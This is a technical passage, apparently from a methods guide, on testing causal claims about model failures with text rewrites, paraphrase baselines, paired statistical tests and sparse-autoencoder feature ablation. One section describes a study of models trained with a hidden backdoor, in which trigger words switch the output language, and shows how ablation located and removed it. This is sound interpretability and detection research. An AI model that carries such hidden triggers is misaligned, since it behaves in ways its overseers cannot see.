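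*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to keep such rewrites narrow. It starts with two answers to the same prompt that received different scores, and a property that might explain the difference. A language model quotes the short passages that show the property, and the procedure continues only if the property is clearly present in the higher-scoring answer and absent or much weaker in the other. A second step edits those passages to remove the property, or edits the matching place in the other answer to add it. The instructions are to leave everything else as it is, including errors, unless the text would otherwise become incoherent. The same procedure should work for prompts if the property is confined to particular words, but it will help less with legal wording that runs through the whole structure of a request.

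### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues accept that the rewriter will have side effects and try to cancel them. Let y be a text with the property and R(y) its score. Write Re(y, 0) for a rewrite without the property and Re(y, 1) for a rewrite with it. The obvious estimate of the property's effect compares the original with its rewrite:

R(y) − R(Re(y, 0))

In their method, called RATE, the model then rewrites the rewrite to put the property back, and the estimate compares the two rewritten texts:

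R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

For failures, R(y) becomes 1 if the model fails on prompt y and 0 if it passes.

The researchers tried this on whether a film review begins with a vowel, which should have no effect on its score. They added typos only to reviews that did begin with a vowel. One such review had a score of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to begin with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. The single rewrite therefore suggests that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while the double rewrite gives an effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate got worse as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

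The rewriter's side effects are guaranteed to cancel only under two assumptions. First, they must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. Legal wording probably violates this, because a rewriter tends to shorten contracts when turning them into plain language and to lengthen plain language when turning it into contracts. The two rewritten versions then still differ in length, and separating the effect of length from the effect of wording requires a design that crosses them. Second, the side effects must add to the score without interacting with the property. If typos cause failures only in legal text, for example, the double rewrite removes both the typos and the failures, so the estimate misses an effect that exists on real requests.

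Comparing the originals with the double rewrites gives a partial check. Both have the property, so their failure rates should be about the same, and a clear difference shows that the rewriter also changed something else that affects failures. Similar rates are weaker evidence that it didn't, because the second rewrite can undo a change made by the first. For example, if the model shortens a request and then lengthens it again, the double rewrite may be about as long as the original even though the plain version in between was much shorter.

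### Text written under steering

SAE features can also help write the variants. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) steered a language model while it wrote by adding a feature's direction at different strengths. They took 300 texts from each of three datasets, including public comments at city council meetings, and had models write a response to each text at 25 strengths per feature. They then measured how much the feature had changed, using the average cosine similarity between the model's activations and the feature's direction. Some features rose steadily with the steering strength, others did nothing at first and then jumped, and some hardly responded. Features in the middle layers generally gave the best combination of a steady response and readable text.

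To use such texts in a failure test, the experimenter would have the steered model rephrase existing requests, then run the model under study on the rephrased prompts without steering. This still tests the property claim, because only the text differs between the runs. The experimenter would also have to measure the feature again on the rephrased text with steering off, since adding a direction to the activations raises their similarity to it whatever words the model produces. This method has the advantage that the variants do not depend on the feature's label, although someone still has to read them to find out which property they vary.

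Steering changes other aspects of the text too, and Feldman and colleagues try to adjust for these with an embedding, a vector that summarises the whole text. But a good embedding also encodes how strongly the feature is present, so holding the embedding fixed leaves almost no comparable texts with and without the feature. They therefore subtract the part of each embedding coordinate that the feature's presence predicts, and adjust for the remainder. In simulations where the true average effect was 5, this gave much smaller errors than adjusting for the full embedding.

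It is unclear how much this would help with real failures. Feldman and colleagues constructed the simulated outcomes from the adjusted embedding, which favours their method. The subtraction also removes any side effect that regularly accompanies the feature. For example, if steering toward legal wording always makes the sentences longer, the adjusted embedding no longer contains that difference in length, so the analysis cannot correct for it.

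### Every edit is a compound treatment

Each of these methods changes other properties along with the intended one. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, call every such edit a compound treatment, a term from causal inference for an intervention that combines several changes. An experimenter can make a request sound less like a legal document by replacing "shall" with "will", splitting long sentences or dropping defined terms. Each of these edits also changes word rarity, sentence structure and token count. If the edits have different effects, there is no single effect of legal wording to measure.

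Yang and colleagues list three responses from the causal literature. An experimenter can define the intervention more narrowly, check whether the effect is stable across several versions, or find conditions under which an average over versions is still meaningful. The first two take little work here. The experimenter can limit the written definition of the property to vocabulary, and can have two people or two models edit the same requests independently. If one set of edits lowers the failure rate by 12 points and the other by 1, the cause is probably something that only one editor changed.

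Yang and colleagues use a version of the third approach. They compare the edit's effect with a *paraphrase baseline*, the change in output from rewordings that keep the meaning and alter about as many tokens as the edit does.

### How much does a paraphrase change?

Their first example uses MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about medical cases. They removed the questions where the patient's gender matters to the answer, which left 919, and swapped every gendered word in the rest. A version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When a language model paraphrased one randomly chosen sentence, changing about the same number of tokens, the answer changed in 14.1% of cases. The difference was not significant, so the 14.9% figure alone does not show that the model's diagnoses depend heavily on gender. A larger version with 70 billion parameters changed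 its answer in 7.4% of cases after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a small but significant difference.

The number of tokens edited can affect how often a model's answers change. Yang and colleagues took 100 medical cases from MedPerturb, a dataset for testing how edits affect clinical models, and had Llama 3.1 8B answer three yes-or-no questions about each. They then paraphrased between 5% and 60% of the tokens. With more paraphrasing, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% for whether the patient could manage at home, and from 5% to 13% for whether the patient needed a visit. It stayed flat for the third question, about tests and referrals, but the model had answered yes for 99 of the 100 original cases, so an effect would have been hard to detect.

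They therefore matched each paraphrase to its edit by the share of tokens changed. The paraphrasing model had up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of the edit's share. If no attempt did, they generally used the closest one that changed fewer tokens than the edit.

An earlier study of MedPerturb had reported that models were sensitive to gender and style. Yang and colleagues repeated its tests, comparing each edit with the matched paraphrases. They used two models, the same three questions, five measures of change and four edits: swapping gender, removing gender, adding uncertain language and adding colourful language. After correction for multiple testing, 5 of the 120 tests were significant, all for colourful language on the smaller model.

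A simpler control is to run the unchanged prompt several times and check whether the edit changes the answer more than random variation between runs does. By that standard, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed an effect, but only 2 of those 14 also showed one against the paraphrases. The two tests use different statistics, so the comparison isn't exact, but the simpler control is clearly too weak. Another control, adding an irrelevant sentence to the start of the prompt, made the style edits seem far more important than they did against the matched paraphrases. The style edits changed many more tokens than the added sentence did.

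A baseline that filters out almost every effect might be too strict, so Yang and colleagues tested theirs with an edit that had to change the answer. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The two models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases, 84 and 96 percentage points more than after the paraphrases. The researchers also asked the same question after adding one year to the patient's age, which should not change the answer. This edit had no clear effect beyond that of the paraphrases, although one of the five measures fell just below the 5% significance threshold for the smaller model.

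The method also found a subtler effect in Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies. Two Qwen3 models classified each of 4,472 people as a professor or a nurse. Changing the subject of a biography to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models. The larger model's flip rate, the share of cases in which its answer changed, was only 0.7 percentage points higher than for the paraphrases, because most of its log-odds were too far from the decision threshold for a shift of 0.5 to change the answer.

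### What the baseline can miss

A null result against the baseline means that the edit did not change the output detectably more than a paraphrase did. The property may still have an effect. Some paraphrases alter the meaning slightly, especially in medical texts, so the edit has to change the output more to exceed the baseline. With 100 cases, only fairly large differences would be detectable.

For long edits the error may go the other way. When an edit changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came within the tolerance, and every miss changed too few tokens, by 27 percentage points on average. One style edit to a text of 58 tokens took 222 token operations, and after 50 attempts the closest paraphrase below that number took 142. Rewriting a contract in plain language is often an edit this large. Its paraphrases may change too little, which would make the legal wording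 look more important than it is. It makes sense to report how many tokens each paraphrase changed and to repeat the analysis on the well-matched pairs.

The choice of measure also matters. A flip rate counts changes in either direction, whereas a failure rate falls only if more answers improve than get worse. In this invented comparison the two edits have the same flip rate:

| Edit to a legal request | Fail to pass | Pass to fail | Flip rate | Fall in failure rate |
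|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 15% | 5% | 20% | 10 points |
| Paraphrase in legal wording | 10% | 10% | 20% | 0 points |

Someone who compared only the flip rates would conclude that plain wording makes no difference. Flip rates based on the answers themselves, as in MedQA, also include changes from one wrong answer to another, which don't affect the failure rate.

This limits what can be concluded from another of Yang and colleagues' results. In DiscrimEval, a template-based test of discrimination in decisions such as loan approvals, describing a person as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of a favourable answer by 1.00 on average. None of the 14 changes of gender, race or age had a significantly larger effect than a matched paraphrase. But these tests measured the size of the changes in output and not their direction, so a paraphrase that made some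 favourable answers more likely and others less likely could match the demographic effect without changing the average. The results from Q-Pain, a set of templates about pain treatment, are more informative. GPT-2 Large showed 5 significant differences between demographic groups, and in 4 of those comparisons a matched paraphrase also significantly shifted the average probability of refusing treatment.

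For failures the direction is known in advance, so the analysis should use it. Let F be the failure rate on each version. The effect of plain wording beyond that of a paraphrase is

(F_plain − F_original) − (F_paraphrase − F_original) = F_plain − F_paraphrase

The main test leaves out the original prompt and compares the plain version with a paraphrase that still has legal wording. A blind checker should confirm that the legal wording is still there. RATE makes much the same comparison, between two rewritten texts. The advantage of the paraphrase is that the experimenter can control how many tokens it changes.

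### Testing the difference

Suppose the company does this for 155 legal requests, with these results:

| | Plain version fails | Plain version passes |
|---|---|---|
| Legal paraphrase fails | 23 | 23 |
| Legal paraphrase passes | 8 | 101 |

The failure rate is 46/155, or 29.7%, with legal wording and 31/155, or 20.0%, with plain wording. Most pairs had the same result in both versions and carry no information about which is worse. The evidence is in the 31 discordant pairs, of which b = 23 improved with plain wording and c = 8 got worse. If wording made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired outcomes of this kind, uses

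z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

which here is 15/√31 = 2.69, for a p-value of 0.007.

This test has several versions, and the choice between them can decide whether a result counts as significant. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five of them in 9,595 scenarios where there was no true difference. The simple version above had an error rate over the intended 5% in 29% of the scenarios, though never above 5.4%. The exact version, which adds up binomial probabilities, was far too cautious, with an average error rate of 2%. They recommend the mid-p version, whose error rate never exceeded 5%. It takes the exact two-sided p-value and subtracts the probability of the observed split.

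In one of Fagerland and colleagues' medical examples, 16 discordant pairs went one way and 6 the other, giving an exact p-value of 0.053 and a mid-p value of 0.035. For the company's 23 and 8, the exact value is 0.011 and the mid-p value is 0.007. The library that Chandrahas (2026) describes in *evalci* uses the exact version for fewer than 25 discordant pairs and a continuity-corrected version otherwise. Fagerland and colleagues advise against both.

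A p-value does not show how large the effect is. The failure rate fell by 9.7 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.8 to 16.6. This supports the claim that legal wording causes some of the failures, but it doesn't confirm the company's written prediction of a fall of at least 5 points, because the interval includes smaller falls.

### How many pairs?

The number of pairs depends on the expected fall in the failure rate, δ, and on the share of pairs that will be discordant, p_d. *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, which compares two screening tests for cancer patients, uses a standard formula for this:

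n = (1.96 √p_d + 0.84 √(p_d − δ²))² / δ²

Here 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Suppose the failure rate falls from 30% to 20%, with 15% of pairs improving and 5% getting worse. Then p_d is 0.20, δ is 0.10, and the formula gives 155 pairs. Other formulas give slightly different answers. Miettinen's formula in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, adapted to a two-sided test, gives about 145.

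If the company instead compared unrelated legal and plain requests, it would need about 294 in each group, or 588 model runs, compared with 310 for the paired test. Pairing saves runs only because the two versions of a request tend to succeed or fail together. If their results were independent, 38% of pairs would be discordant and the paired test would need 296 pairs, so pairing would save nothing. A small pilot with 30 or 40 pairs gives a rough estimate of p_d before the company runs the rest.

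Detecting smaller effects takes many more pairs. The company would need 469 pairs to detect a fall of 5 percentage points, from 23.75% to 18.75%, if 10% of pairs improved and 5% got worse. Its confirmation set of 1,000 requests contains only about 400 with legal wording.

### Repeated answers, related prompts and many features

A model that samples its answers may fail on a prompt once and pass the next time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of model evaluations, separates this randomness from the variation between prompts. With n prompts and K answers to each version, the variance of the average difference is

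(ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n

where ω² is the variance of the true difference across prompts, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances of the answers to the two versions. More answers per prompt shrink only the last two terms. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 prompts, going from one answer to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Past a certain point, new prompts are worth more than new answers.

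Lowering the sampling temperature also reduces the randomness, but Miller advises against it. It changes the model's behaviour, and it can turn variation among answers to the same prompt into variation between prompts, which repeated sampling can't reduce. For example, a prompt that fails 40% of the time might never fail at a lower temperature.

Repeated answers to the same request are not independent observations. If each request has three plain rewrites and the model answers each one five times, all fifteen results still come from one request. The simplest remedy is to average them, so that each request contributes one difference d_i between its failure rates with plain and legal wording. McNemar's test no longer applies to these fractions, but the average difference over n requests has a standard error of √(Var(d)/n), and an average more than about two standard errors from zero is significant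 at the 5% level.

Requests can also be related to one another, for example because they come from the same template. In that case the deviations from the average should first be added up within each cluster c of related requests:

SE = (1/n) √( Σ_c ( Σ_{i in c} (d_i − d̄) )² )

If the requests in a cluster tend to deviate in the same direction, the sum of their deviations is large and the standard error grows. Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error of a model's score on a reading test with several questions per passage. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes an alternative, a mixed-effects model that gives each cluster its own random shift. The model estimates a single variance for all the shifts, so it is less reliable if requests are much more alike in some clusters than in others.

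Testing several candidates also requires a correction for multiple comparisons. Holm's method compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, which suits a first pass over a long list. Chandrahas stresses that the correction has to cover every comparison made, including unreported ones. In a ranking of nine language models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant after correction for all 36 pairs.

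With ten candidates, the correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.005, which raises the number of pairs in the worked example from 155 to 264 for each property. The experimenter can use one set of pairs for all features with the same label, because the edit changes the text and all of those features can be read in the same runs.

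## Ablating the feature

Ablation removes the feature's contribution while keeping the prompt fixed. Editing the prompt can't isolate the feature in this way, because it also changes everything else the model computes from the text. If the feature helps produce the failures, ablating it on prompts where it fires should lower the failure rate. But every ablation method also changes something besides the feature, so the experimenter has to compare the result with control runs that share those other changes.

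### Three ways to remove a feature

The most direct method subtracts what the feature adds. With v = 0, the edit formula from the first section becomes

x′ = x − f_i(x) d_i

for each token at the site. The reconstruction error stays in x′, and tokens on which the feature is silent do not change at all. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, prefers this form because it has no strength to tune.

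A second method gives the model the SAE's reconstruction in place of x, without the features in some set S:

x̂_−S = b + Σ_{j not in S} f_j(x) d_j

This also discards the error e, which can do more harm than removing the features. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that removing the errors of residual-stream SAEs severely impaired two language models' performance on a simple grammar task.

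Mean ablation sets the feature to its average value f̄_i over some reference prompts:

x′ = x + (f̄_i − f_i(x)) d_i

Mean ablation is meant to keep activations close to typical ones, but the typical value of a sparse feature is zero. Suppose the legal-wording feature is 6 on 5% of tokens and 0 on the rest. Its mean is 0.3, so mean ablation lowers it from 6 to 0.3 on the active tokens and raises it from 0 to 0.3 on the other 95%. If the reference prompts are all legal requests, the mean will be higher and the "ablated" run will keep more of the feature. Marks and colleagues use a separate mean for each token position, which works for sentences from a template but not for customer requests, where the fortieth token could be anything. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a variant that draws random values from the feature's distribution, either at every token or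 only where the feature fires. Restricting it to tokens where the feature fires avoids adding the feature to tokens that lacked it.

None of these methods removes the same amount on every prompt. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure the amount against a matched prompt. Let p be the component's value on the prompt, q its value on the matched prompt and v the value that the ablation sets. The dose, as a multiple of the natural difference, is

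k = (p − v) / (p − q)

If the legal-wording feature is 8 on a legal request and 0 on its plain version, zero ablation gives k = 1, the same change that the rewording makes. If the plain version has 6, zero ablation gives k = 4, which goes far beyond anything the rewording does. (Copying in q itself fixes the dose at 1, and is better suited to asking whether the text property acts through the feature.)

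Even plain subtraction has side effects. Feature directions overlap, so subtracting one also shifts the input to other features' encoders. The next layer rescales its input to a standard size, so removing a large component slightly enlarges the rest. Subtraction can also be incomplete, because an SAE trained with a penalty on total activation understates how active its features are. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a study of a small artificial model, Bal (2026) kept the same features active in such an SAE and re-optimised their values, which rose by 22.5% on average. If a language model's SAE understated a feature by that much, subtraction would leave about 18% of the feature's contribution in the reconstruction error.

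### Layer, tokens and sets of features

An ablation affects only the layers after it. If the layer is too late, attention may have already copied the information from the ablated token to others, and the model will use it from there. If the layer is too early, the model may not have computed the relevant information yet. The written plan for the legal-wording feature already specifies ablating it at one layer, on all tokens of the request. Anyone who tries several layers and reports the best should confirm that choice on new prompts.

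Ablating a single feature tests the effect of that feature alone. Ablating a set of features can also catch near-duplicates, but it removes more of the activation and does not show which feature in the set mattered. It makes sense to run both tests, and to compare the set with control sets of the same size and activity.

### Controls

If the ablation replaces x with a reconstruction, the baseline is a run with the full reconstruction and no feature changed. The effect of the features is the failure rate with x̂_−S minus the failure rate with x̂. If the ablation instead subtracts the features' contribution directly from x, a run with no feature changed should reproduce the original model's outputs. If it doesn't, the code has a bug.

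The next control ablates random features, but choosing them uniformly from the dictionary makes the comparison far too weak. In the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, a random feature has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being active on a given token, so ablating it will almost always do nothing. The control features should be active on about the same share of the same prompts as the candidate, and ablating them should remove a similar amount. Since the feature directions have length 1, the squared amount removed from a prompt is Σ_t f_i(x_t)², summed over its tokens. With twenty such controls, a candidate that is no different from them has a 1 in 21 chance, or just under 5%, of lowering failures more than all of them.

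Prompts on which the feature is inactive provide another check. Subtracting the feature's contribution doesn't change the model's activations on these prompts, so any difference in failures comes from random sampling or a bug. Mean ablation and replacing activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction can change activations even when the feature is inactive, so the same prompts can be used to measure the side effects of those methods.

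The last control is to measure performance on other tasks. The feature should fire on some of them, because subtracting it cannot do any damage where it never fires. A general benchmark may therefore not be enough. For the legal-wording feature, the other tasks should include some that use legal text, such as summarising contracts or finding dates in them.

### Features for broken grammar

Two studies from 2026 show why these comparisons matter. In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) looked for features that detect ungrammatical sentences and lower the probability the model gives them. They used BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ in one word, where one sentence in each pair breaks one of 13 kinds of rule, such as subject-verb agreement. In each of six models, they ranked features by how much more active the features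 were on the ungrammatical sentences, then took the top few (15 for GPT-2).

They ran every sentence three times at each of four layers: with the SAE in place and nothing changed, with the selected features at zero, and with equally many random features at zero. Let Δ_bad and Δ_good be the changes in the log-likelihood of the ungrammatical and the grammatical sentence, relative to the first run. A rule counted as confirmed only if one layer met three criteria:

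1. Δ_bad is positive on average and larger than with random features.
2. Δ_good is within 0.05 of zero and not significantly different from its value with random features.
3. The ablation favours the ungrammatical sentence over the grammatical one, and does so more than random ablation.

Depending on the model, between 6 and 13 of the 13 rules met the first criterion with statistical significance. At most 6 met the second in any model. Only one rule, in GPT-2, significantly met all three.

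Subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 illustrates why the first criterion is not enough. Ablating the selected features raised the log-likelihood of the ungrammatical sentences by 0.26, while ablating random features lowered it by 0.02. But ablating the selected features also raised the log-likelihood of the correct sentences by 0.23, so these features apparently affect the likelihood the model assigns to such sentences in general, rather than specifically detecting agreement errors.

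The third criterion is less informative than its description suggests, because it also depends on how strongly the model preferred the correct sentence before ablation. It requires the difference in log-likelihood between the two sentences after ablation to be positive. For ellipsis, ablation raised the log-likelihood of the ungrammatical sentences by 0.38 and of the grammatical ones by 0.29, but the rule failed the criterion because the model still preferred the grammatical ones by 3.36. Comparing Δ_bad with Δ_good directly shows that ablation favoured the ungrammatical sentence for 12 of the 13 rules in GPT-2, at the layers for which Hardy and Padó give details. The second criterion doesn't have this problem, and no rule met it at those layers. The random features matched the selected ones only in number, which makes the first criterion easier to pass. The negative result therefore rests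 mostly on the damage to correct sentences.

For failures, the equivalent of a correct sentence is a prompt on which the feature fires but the model still passes. Ablating the feature should leave most of those answers unchanged.

### Backdoor triggers

The second study, *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), examined a behaviour whose cause was known. It used Gaperon, a family of English-French models trained to have a harmless backdoor, or hidden response. Three Latin-sounding words at the end of an English prompt make the model continue in French, and three others make it continue in German.

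The researchers ranked features by how well each one separated triggered prompts from translation requests and ordinary text. They measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. They then generated continuations of 100 triggered prompts without the SAE, with its full reconstruction, and with a reconstruction that left out up to ten of the top-ranked features. A language-identification program labelled the continuations. The researchers counted an ablation only if the model still produced the target language at least half the time with the full reconstruction.

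These are some of the results for the model with 8 billion parameters:

| Site | Target | Best F1 | Target language with full reconstruction | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, residual stream | French | 0.999 | 82% | 3% |
| Layer 15, residual stream | German | 0.999 | 92% | 0% |
| Layer 15, attention output | French | 1.000 | 97% | 100% |
| Layer 15, residual stream, less sparse SAE | French | 1.000 | 0% | Not counted |
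| Layer 31, residual stream | French | 0.32 | 71% | 77% |

The fourth row shows why the validity rule is needed. This SAE had a perfect detector of the trigger, but its reconstruction stopped the model from switching to French even with no features ablated. Someone who compared the ablated run with the original model would have wrongly attributed the whole change to the ablated features.

SAEs trained without the trigger had a similar problem. At layer 15, the reconstructions that gave the researchers their best steering results lowered the rate of French to 16% and of German to 0% before any ablation. The same problem could easily affect tests of failures on unusual inputs, since an SAE trained on ordinary text may not reconstruct whatever is unusual about them. Keeping the reconstruction error avoids the problem, but then the cause of the failure may be in the error, which has no features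 to ablate.

The third row shows most clearly why correlation is not enough to establish cause. A feature in the attention output identified the trigger perfectly, but ablating it and the other candidates did nothing to stop the French output. Ablation in the residual stream nearly eliminated the behaviour, and single features accounted for most of the effect. The best one lowered the French rate by 67 points, compared with 79 for the whole set, and the German rate by 90 points, compared with 92. The models went back to English in 89% and 97% of cases, so they had not simply stopped producing recognisable language.

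The two successes still warrant caution because they are among the best results of a search over several SAEs, and none of the three conditions uses random features. Both successes also came from SAEs trained to use about one active feature per token. If only one feature is active on the last word of the trigger, ablating it leaves little more than the constant b at that token. This would nearly blank out the token, a much larger change than removing one feature among a hundred.

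### A classifier that relied on gender

In Marks and colleagues' main application, ablation improved a model's answers. They trained a simple classifier on a language model's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed using gender alone. They tested it on a set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

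In the small model Pythia-70M, the researchers used attribution to find 67 features important to the classifier's output. They read examples for each feature and set to zero the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession, such as those that promoted words associated with women. They did the same with 43 of 46 features in Gemma 2 2B. The table shows the classifier's accuracy at predicting profession on the balanced set and how often its answer matched the person's gender, for which 50% is ideal.

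| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Equally many random features ablated | 61.8% | 87.5% | 67.3% | 82.3% |
| Features judged irrelevant ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| The same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Features chosen using the balanced labels ablated | 88.5% | 54.3% | 80.8% | 53.7% |
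| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

Ablating the features in Pythia cut the failure rate from 38.1% to 11.5%. General damage cannot explain this, because a classifier that guessed would fail half the time. Accuracy on the worst-performing of the four groups, such as male nurses, rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. The researchers chose the features without any labels that separated gender from profession, and in Pythia these features worked as well as ones chosen with such labels. Ablating the same number of neurons, chosen with those labels, raised worst-group accuracy to 75.5%.

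Gemma's result is more mixed. The classifier's predictions stopped following gender, but its worst-group accuracy was only 50.0% until retraining raised it to 92.9%. Retraining on the same biased data did not restore the reliance on gender, which suggests the ablation had removed most of the gender information available to the classifier and had also damaged some of what it needed to predict profession. Here too, the random features matched the ablated ones only in number, so the nearly unchanged second row is weak evidence. The improvement is strong evidence that the 55 features together caused many of the failures, but it does not show what any one of them contributed.

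### When failures fall because of damage

A drop in failures after an ablation is harder to interpret when the model needs some ability to produce the failure, because the ablation may have damaged that ability. A model that can no longer write French will pass a test for unwanted French. A model that gives shorter and vaguer answers may make fewer errors that a grader can identify. If a model does worse than chance, damage that makes it guess will also lower the failure rate. GPT-2 failed on 93.3% of the "keys" prompts, so an ablation that made it choose between the two names at random would cut the failure rate to 50%.

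Suppose the company ablates the legal-wording feature and gets one of two results:

| Run | Failures on the 400 requests where the feature fires | Failures on other tasks with legal text |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 23% | 12% |
| Random features of equal activity ablated | 22% | 12% |
| Legal-wording feature ablated, result A | 16% | 12% |
| Legal-wording feature ablated, result B | 16% | 19% |

Result A supports the feature claim. With result B, the model may have lost its ability to read legal text, and the company should look at the answers before deciding why fewer of them failed. In both cases the main comparison is with ablating random features on the same prompts, so the paired test from the previous section applies. Reporting how many passes became failures also helps, because a 7-point fall in the failure rate could mean that 8% of answers improved and 1% got worse, or that 17% improved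 and 10% got worse, in which case most of the changes cancel out.

### When ablation changes nothing

If ablating a feature has no effect, that is weak evidence that the feature doesn't cause the failure. The simplest explanation is that the feature wasn't active, so there was nothing to remove. Bal studied this in a toy model that compresses 32 input variables into 8 numbers and represents 22 of them well. Because he knew the true variables, he could match each one to the SAE feature with the closest direction, present that variable alone, and ablate the feature. In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features (77%) never fired when their variable was present, which Bal calls being causally inert. In a good SAE, 2 of the 22 were inert.

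Only one of the 17 inert features behind the 77% passed the standard test of recovery, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with the true direction, although Bal describes the figure as a share of features that had passed it. When he repeated the experiment with a fully reproducible procedure, 3 of the 18 features that passed in the poor SAE were inert, and again 2 of 22 in the good one.

The cases in the good SAE are still informative because their cosine similarity was above 0.999. The toy model stored two variables in opposite directions along one axis, and the SAE learned a single feature for that axis. A feature's activation cannot be negative, so the feature fired for one variable and never for the other. Ablating it had no effect on the second variable, but steering in the reverse of the feature's direction changed that variable strongly.

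These percentages are weak evidence of how often this happens in language models. The toy model is tiny, the variables appeared one at a time, and the repeat used one training run per SAE. Bal also tried 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2 small. Only 7 had a feature that passed a much lower threshold of 0.5, and one of those features never fired. The problem can affect candidates chosen by attribution, because OpenAI's formula attributes an effect to a feature's direction even where its SAE activation is zero. It cannot affect a candidate chosen because it fires on failures when the ablation is tested on those same prompts. The experimenter should record how often the feature fired at the site before interpreting a null result.

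The feature may also be one of several that represent the same concept. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that larger dictionaries often split existing features into more selective versions instead of adding new concepts. If a "legal wording" feature has split into separate features for contracts, statutes and terms of service, ablating one leaves most of the signal in place.

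How an SAE divides a concept also depends on its training run. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs from different random starts on the same layer of an image model. He paired features by direction, ablated each one separately, and counted a pair as equivalent if the two changes in the model's output differed by at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs met this criterion, depending on the setting, and no shuffled pairs did.

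Similar directions are not enough, because the two features may fire on different tokens. Li compares what they remove at the edited layer with

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the directions, ρ the cosine between the two features' activations across tokens, and r the ratio of their overall sizes. Suppose the second feature has exactly the same direction but fires on only half of the activity, with the same values there. Then c is 1, r and ρ are both 0.71, and the error is 0.5, twice the limit of 0.25. This cheap calculation predicted the result of the full test wrongly for at most 1.3% of pairs in any setting. Li worked with images, so the rates may differ for text, but a null result from one SAE is more convincing if a second SAE gives the same answer.

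Later parts of the model can also make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) gave this its name after finding that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found imperfect, noisy compensation in several models. In the name-completion task, three attention heads, components that move information between tokens, help GPT-2 small write the correct name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the model's preference for that name by only 0.28 logits, from 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together.

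Gong and colleagues find such backups by ablating each component in the intact model and again after ablating the first group, then ranking components by how much the effect grows. This separated the eight backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where guessing would score 0.5. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. The same procedure could work for features. After ablating the legal-wording feature, the company would look for other features whose ablation now has a larger effect, then ablate them together. It could also hold later components at their values from the unedited run. When Gong and colleagues did this with the heads they had found, the model's preference for the right name fell sharply.

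Ahmad and colleagues dispute that anything "takes over" after ablation. In four models that judged statements true or false, they changed one or two important neurons in graded steps and measured how much each of 81 later components supported the right answer. For 68 components, this contribution changed roughly in proportion to the change in the neurons, and 52 of those had been working against the neurons. On this account, these components always oppose the neurons, and they do so less when the neurons are ablated. They tested one task, and neither group ablated SAE features, so it is unclear how much compensation to expect when only one feature is removed. Under either account, removing a feature that the model uses may not prevent failures, so a null result doesn't show that the model doesn't use the feature.

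The ablated layer may also be too late in the model to affect the failure. At layer 31 of the Gaperon model, the top-ranked features mostly promoted common French words. The output language was in effect already set by then, and the rate of French was 77% after ablating these features, slightly above the 71% before. It is worth testing an earlier layer before dropping the candidate.

The measured effect of ablation also depends on the prompts. Munigety found that ablating a name feature in GPT-2 lowered the preference for that name by 0.89 logits on average with the usual sentences, but by only 0.42 when he rephrased them as "it was Paul who handed a book to", even though the features still fired strongly. For one name the effect fell from 0.85 to 0.08, so an experimenter who had tried only the second phrasing would have ruled out a feature that matters in the first.

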